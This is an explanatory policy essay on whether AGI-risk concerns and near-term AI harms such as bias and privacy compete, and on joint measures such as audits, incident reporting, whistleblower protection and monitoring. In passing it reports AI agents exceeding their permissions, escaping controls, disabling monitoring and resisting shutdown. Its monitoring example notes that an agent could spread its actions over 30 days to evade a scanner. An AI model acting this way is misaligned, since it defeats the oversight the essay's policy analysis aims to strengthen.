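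Congress tried again in 2024. A new draft dropped the sections on civil rights and algorithms, which cost it the support of civil rights groups, and the committee's chair cancelled a vote in June after Republican leaders objected. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies check automated decisions for bias and other harms, has made less progress. Its sponsors introduced it in 2019 and have reintroduced it several times, but no committee has approved it.

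Congress passed neither these proposals nor the AGI bills, so the AGI bills did not take their place. AGI did not dominate its discussions either. Only one of the nine private forums on AI that the Senate held in the autumn of 2023 concentrated on doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with work, elections, privacy and copyright. Congress's main AI law of 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, addresses a present harm. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

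California is a better place to look for competition between the two concerns, because its legislature has considered many bills on each. The most prominent bill of each kind failed in 2024. A bill against discrimination by automated decision systems died in the legislature in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the frontier AI safety bill, Senate Bill 1047, in September. Technology companies had lobbied against both.

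The results differed in 2025, when Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the disclosure law for frontier developers, and two weeks later vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. Concern about AGI probably did not distract from the workplace bill, because the legislature passed both bills, and on the day of the veto Newsom signed a law to protect children and others from harmful companion chatbots. The most likely explanation is the number of firms each law would affect. Senate Bill 53 covers a few very large developers, whereas the workplace bill would have covered employers throughout the state, and Newsom objected that it would impose notices on any business that used even harmless tools. The same explanation fits the European Union's delay to its high-risk rules.

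The American bills on bias and privacy failed mainly because of business opposition and disputes over whether federal law should override state law. The same two obstacles have held back bills on AGI risk. Concern about AGI could still take attention from bias and privacy, because senators and their staff have limited time. Someone who spends a month learning about model weights has less time for credit scoring. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

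### Did near-term harms delay preparation for AGI?

Some people who worry about AGI make the opposite complaint. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect the arguments of researchers who dismiss the risk, including the view that other problems take priority. They cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who prefers to focus on immediate, clearly defined problems rather than an uncertain future. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy think there is no need to choose, because many technical problems matter both now and later. They compare waiting for clear signs of danger to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning.

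Their survey sorts and answers arguments, but does not measure whether anyone delayed anything. Governments' records give the complaint only modest support. Neither the Obama administration in 2016 nor British ministers in 2021 were spending so much on bias that they had nothing left for alignment. Officials did not expect AGI soon, so they would probably have done no more about it even if they had ignored bias.

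Attention to present harms shaped the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, which left out general-purpose models. When negotiators later decided to cover these models, they could add the new duties to a bill already under discussion. Britain, which had no such bill, still has no duties of this kind.

Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 1047 is stronger evidence. He complained that the bill applied to the largest models regardless of whether they made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was citing concerns about near-term harms as reasons to reject a law against catastrophes. Companies had also warned him that the bill would drive the industry out of California, so it is difficult to know which argument persuaded him. If concern about near-term harms did delay preparation for catastrophes, the delay lasted about a year,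 until he signed the weaker Senate Bill 53.

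## Proposals to deal with near-term harms and AGI risk together

Some researchers think governments have to choose between addressing near-term harms and AGI risk less often than it might seem from the debate. They want to classify AI risks differently, bring together the people who study them, and look for measures that help with both. Independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection fit this approach fairly well, but monitoring how people use AI fits it less well because a measure against one danger can make another worse.

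### Four questions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They found that researchers use them to cover four different questions: how capable an AI system is, when its effects come, how certain the harm is, and how large it could be. Each of these is a matter of degree. A 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues as those society is already dealing with, but long-term issues as those that arise only or mostly once AI is far more advanced. The first definition is based on timing and the second on capability, so an issue such as the attack on Hugging Face could count as both.

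Three examples show how the questions come apart:

| Question | Biased hiring software | AI agents that exceed their permissions | A future AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is the system? | Often quite simple | Among the most capable today | At or above human level in most mental work |
| When do the effects come? | Now, though a rejection can lower someone's income for decades | Now, and probably more often as companies give agents more access | Unknown |
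| How certain is the harm? | Well documented | Several cases in 2026, but nobody knows how common they are | Disputed |
| How large could it be? | Serious for each applicant, and widespread if many employers buy one product | Limited so far, but much larger if agents disrupted a power grid | Anything from very little to human extinction |

Hiring software fits the label "near-term" fairly well, and AGI fits "long-term", but AI agents don't fit either label well. If a government has one team for fairness and another for AGI, neither might take responsibility for agents. Prunkl and Whittlestone also worry that researchers neglect the lasting effects of today's systems. For example, products that need a lot of data may change what people regard as private, and a later government might be unable to restore the old expectations.

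The labels also cause misunderstandings. In 2016 Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Nick Bostrom's argument about the risk did not require superintelligence to be close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

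Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. A person who believes that society should help the worst off first may choose to work on discrimination no matter when AGI arrives. The four questions help identify such disagreements, but they don't give a minister a way to weigh harm that is certain to affect thousands of job applicants against harm that might affect everyone.

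### Two groups of researchers who rarely work together

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that researchers worried about advanced AI and those working on bias and privacy need each other. The first group should take an interest in present policy, because the rules and partnerships that governments set up now could affect what happens much later. The first draft of the EU's AI Act had this kind of effect. The second group could use the first group's forecasts and contingency plans. For example, a privacy regulator that had anticipated AI agents might have published its guidance before companies started selling them.

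Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) tried to measure this separation in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, of which 95.4 per cent were classed as not seriously engaging with the other field. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright, and 59 combined the two fields' concerns. Silence about the other field is therefore much more common in this research than the public quarrel would suggest. But a high figure was to be expected, since a paper on fair credit scoring, for example, has no particular need to discuss AGI. A language model classified the papers, and when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed with it only moderately.

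*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. It reports that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields. The 83.1 per cent figure overstates the divide. It matches the paper's separate figures for safety (73.5 per cent) and ethics (68.2 per cent) if the calculation leaves out authors whose papers contained keywords from both fields. Those authors made up 51 per cent of the network. Some of them may have used only one word from the other field, so the extent of the divide is uncertain.

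### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing why

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that people focused on near-term harms and people focused on AGI risk could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed in constitutional law. In such an agreement, the parties support the same measure for different reasons and postpone the debate over those reasons. Governments with very different beliefs adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

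Stix and Maas set two conditions. The underlying disagreement must be hard to resolve, at least in the time available, and the parties must share a practical problem that needs urgent action. The dispute over AGI seems to meet the first condition, since more than ten years of argument have not settled it. Whether it meets the second depends on the measure. Stix and Maas admit that they assume AI policy is urgent, which some would dispute.

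The four proposed areas of agreement are caution in publishing research that criminals could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate against disinformation, and protection of people's independence from hidden surveillance and manipulation. The last directly concerns privacy, and people with different worries could support the same limits on surveillance. Someone worried about the present might think companies and police forces already collect too much personal data, while someone worried about the distant future might fear that a government with advanced AI could shape its citizens' opinions so thoroughly that its own values became permanent.

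Stix and Maas describe three main weaknesses:

- *The agreement may be brittle.* Because the parties never discussed their reasons, they do not know when they will stop agreeing. They might all support incident reporting until an official asks whether a biased decision counts as an incident.
- *It may end a useful debate too early.* Two groups that quickly settle on one policy might have come to prefer a better one if they had kept talking.
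- *It may produce only a vague principle.* Everybody can agree that developers should be responsible, but that does not tell a company what to do. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, because the parties lose the open argument and gain no policy.

Governments have often promised to align AI with human values without saying what they will do. Stix and Maas recommend tying any agreement to specific actions, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

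### Could many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the assumption that near-term harms and existential risk are separate problems. The paper contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

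Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, criminals break into homes through connected appliances, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, although no single AI system planned any of this.

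Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is an awkward example, though, because societies largely recovered from it. She answers the objection that nobody could predict so many interacting causes by arguing that this is a reason to monitor them more closely. Her scenario shows how a collapse might happen, but she does not estimate its probability and leaves the modelling to later research.

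If Kasirzadeh is right, governments should give research on how social harms build up as much attention as research on superintelligence. She also proposes two layers of oversight. Bodies responsible for different sectors would look for harms that reinforce each other and share what they found, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI.

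This gives people worried about extinction a reason to care about disinformation, insecure power grids and mass surveillance. It gives them much less reason to care about the families waiting for housing benefit. Their treatment is unjust, but it is hard to argue that a delay for a few thousand households brings civilisation closer to collapse. A government that ranked near-term harms by how much they contribute to catastrophe might put discrimination against small minorities near the bottom. The case for correcting the benefits system rests on fairness, whether or not its failures make catastrophe more likely.

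### Three measures that serve both concerns

Independent audits for bias and for loss of control need similar legal rules. An outsider needs the right to examine the system, and the company should not be able to choose a lenient auditor or withhold the findings. But the tests differ. For hiring software, an auditor would compare how often similarly qualified men and women reach an interview. For an AI agent, the auditor might put it in a closed environment, give it a task that is easier to finish by exceeding its permissions, and check whether the company's monitoring detects any violation. One law could authorise both audits, but the government would have to pay for two kinds of expertise.

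Researchers in both fields already doubt many of the tests that companies use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 163 papers in their collection engaged with the other field, and about three quarters of those from each side discussed how much evidence is needed to support a claim that a system is safe. People from both camps have also campaigned together, for example through an open letter asking for a "safe harbour" to protect independent researchers who test AI products in good faith (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*).

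It is harder to use one incident-reporting system for both kinds of harm because they differ in who causes them and how they are noticed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that policymakers set up better reporting by frontier developers, which would help with escaped agents but would miss a small firm that sells hiring software. Discrimination is also harder to report than an agent's break-in to a computer, which happens at a particular time, because discrimination usually appears only in statistics and a rejected applicant may never suspect it.

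A joint scheme could therefore require companies to report two kinds of problem. They would report any case in which an AI agent gained unauthorised access, switched off its monitoring or resisted a shutdown. They would also report large gaps in outcomes between groups. American employment regulators have long treated it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of another's. By that standard, a company would have to report software that passed 30 per cent of male applicants and 21 per cent of female ones, because the women's rate would be 70 per cent of the men's. The gap would not prove discrimination, but it would give the regulator a reason to investigate. The reports on agents would give governments some of the early warning of AGI risk that they otherwise lack.

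Whistleblower protection helps where an audit or a reporting rule has failed. An engineer might discover that her employer's software marks down women who have taken maternity leave, and a researcher at an AI company might learn that managers hid the fact that an AI agent had escaped its controls. Both could lose their jobs for speaking up. The engineer may be better protected, because discrimination is already illegal and many whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking. Building a model that might escape control is often legal, so the researcher needs a law that also covers reports of serious danger.

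California's Senate Bill 53 protects workers who report catastrophic risks, but it covers only certain employees of frontier developers and would not help the engineer. A law that protected any worker who reported either unlawful treatment or a serious danger from an AI system would cover both cases. Some reports would be mistaken, however, and reports could expose trade secrets or details useful to criminals. The law could reduce that danger by requiring workers to go to a regulator first, and to a newspaper only if the regulator failed to act.

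### Measures that protect against one danger only

The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations covers some of the most powerful models. A hiring program might need only 10^18, ten million times fewer, and still treat thousands of applicants unfairly. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover an enormous number of harmless programs.

The better answer is to add a second rule based on use, so that any system that helps decide who gets a job must meet fairness requirements, however small it is. The EU and South Korea have both combined the two approaches. But a regulator still has to divide its staff between them, and both rules could miss a cheaply trained model that has dangerous abilities but no sensitive official use.

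Monitoring for dangerous behaviour conflicts more directly with privacy, because a company has to examine what people and agents do, and the records may contain medical questions, love letters and business secrets. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, surveillance is one of the harms that build up to the collapse. Monitoring can also treat groups unequally. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research which found that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups. A program that scans for threatening language could make similar mistakes.

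Suppose a digital ministry has to decide what the provider of a popular AI service must monitor. In this example, which uses invented figures, customers use the service 200 million times a month, and 20 million of these sessions involve an agent that takes actions, such as running programs or logging in to websites. Of the 200 million sessions, 200 are dangerous. In 120 of those, an agent exceeds its permissions, and in the other 80, a person asks a chatbot for help with a serious crime.

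The ministry could require the provider to scan everything. If the scanner detects 90 per cent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, it will find 180 dangerous sessions but also flag about 200,000 innocent ones. The ministry could instead limit scanning to agents' actions. An attempt to steal a password or delete a log is easier to define than a suspicious conversation, so suppose the scanner still catches 90 per cent of dangerous sessions but wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of innocent ones.

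| | Scan everything | Scan agents' actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions scanned each month | 200 million | 20 million |
| Dangerous sessions found | 180 | 108 |
| Innocent sessions flagged | about 200,000 | about 2,000 |
| Flagged sessions for each dangerous one | about 1,100 | about 20 |

Given these figures, the ministry could reasonably choose the narrower rule. Staff would open a customer's records only after the scanner flagged an action, the provider would delete unflagged records after 30 days, and the police would need a warrant. An outside auditor would check whether the scanner flagged some groups more than others. The ministry would be stricter about internal tests, requiring developers to record everything their agents do and keep the records for several years. These tests involve no customers whose privacy needs protecting, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in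 a test.

The ministry would give up 72 detections a month. The chatbot might still refuse to help those people, but nobody would investigate them. The ministry also could no longer search old customer records for a slow attack, so a very capable agent might spread its actions over more than 30 days to avoid detection. About 2,000 innocent customers a month would still have a stranger look at their work. If one of the 80 criminal conversations could lead to a deadly epidemic, the ministry might make an exception and scan all conversations for biological weapons. It would then have to stop later ministers from extending the exception to tax evasion or political protest.

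In this example, preparing for AGI conflicts with privacy less than it first appears, because investigators trying to detect loss of control mostly need to know what the machine did. Detecting misuse is more intrusive because it requires knowing what the customer wanted. Records of the machine's actions can still expose private information, since an agent that answers someone's email leaves records full of other people's messages.

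### Does agreement hide a contest over money and power?

Some critics reject the search for common ground because they believe the two camps are competing for money and influence, and that a friendly joint statement would help whichever side already has more. According to Bristow and colleagues, who favour cooperation, people working on present harms say the AGI risk camp has been better at recruiting students, placing sympathetic people in government and shaping official responses. They also argue that talk of extinction encourages complicated rules that only large AI companies can afford to follow.

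Bristow and colleagues think that many of these critics would work with people worried about AGI in return for reasonable concessions. One is to acknowledge that talking about existential risk helps technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. People worried about AGI could accept this without giving up their own view, but it would be a small concession and would not shift any funding.

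Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that they left out funding, lobbying and directly conflicting goals, and that funding and lobbying may be the main causes of the most hostile exchanges. Critics may also notice that Kasirzadeh works for both Google DeepMind and a university. One of the study's results partly supports the sceptics. Public oversight with real powers was a theme in 13 of the 38 safety papers that combined the two fields' concerns, but in only 1 of the 21 such ethics papers. It was a theme in 7 of the 26 ethics papers that rejected the other field's approach. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the ethics researchers who care most about enforceable rules see little value in bringing the two fields together.

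Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend separating the assessment of a risk from the politics of risk. Better tests might improve the assessment by showing how often AI agents exceed their permissions, but they cannot settle the political question of whether a government should hire another discrimination inspector or another specialist in AI agents. People who accept both kinds of risk can still disagree about how much attention each deserves. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to the outsized attention AGI receives when highly capable models already need governing.

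The critics' suspicion is a good reason for any joint policy to specify how resources are divided. A government that created one regulator for both concerns could give each its own budget and publish how many staff worked on each. It could also give organisations that represent affected people, such as benefit claimants, a formal say in what the regulator investigates. Without such terms, a regulator with 100 inspectors could assign 90 of them to frontier models and leave most hiring software uninspected.
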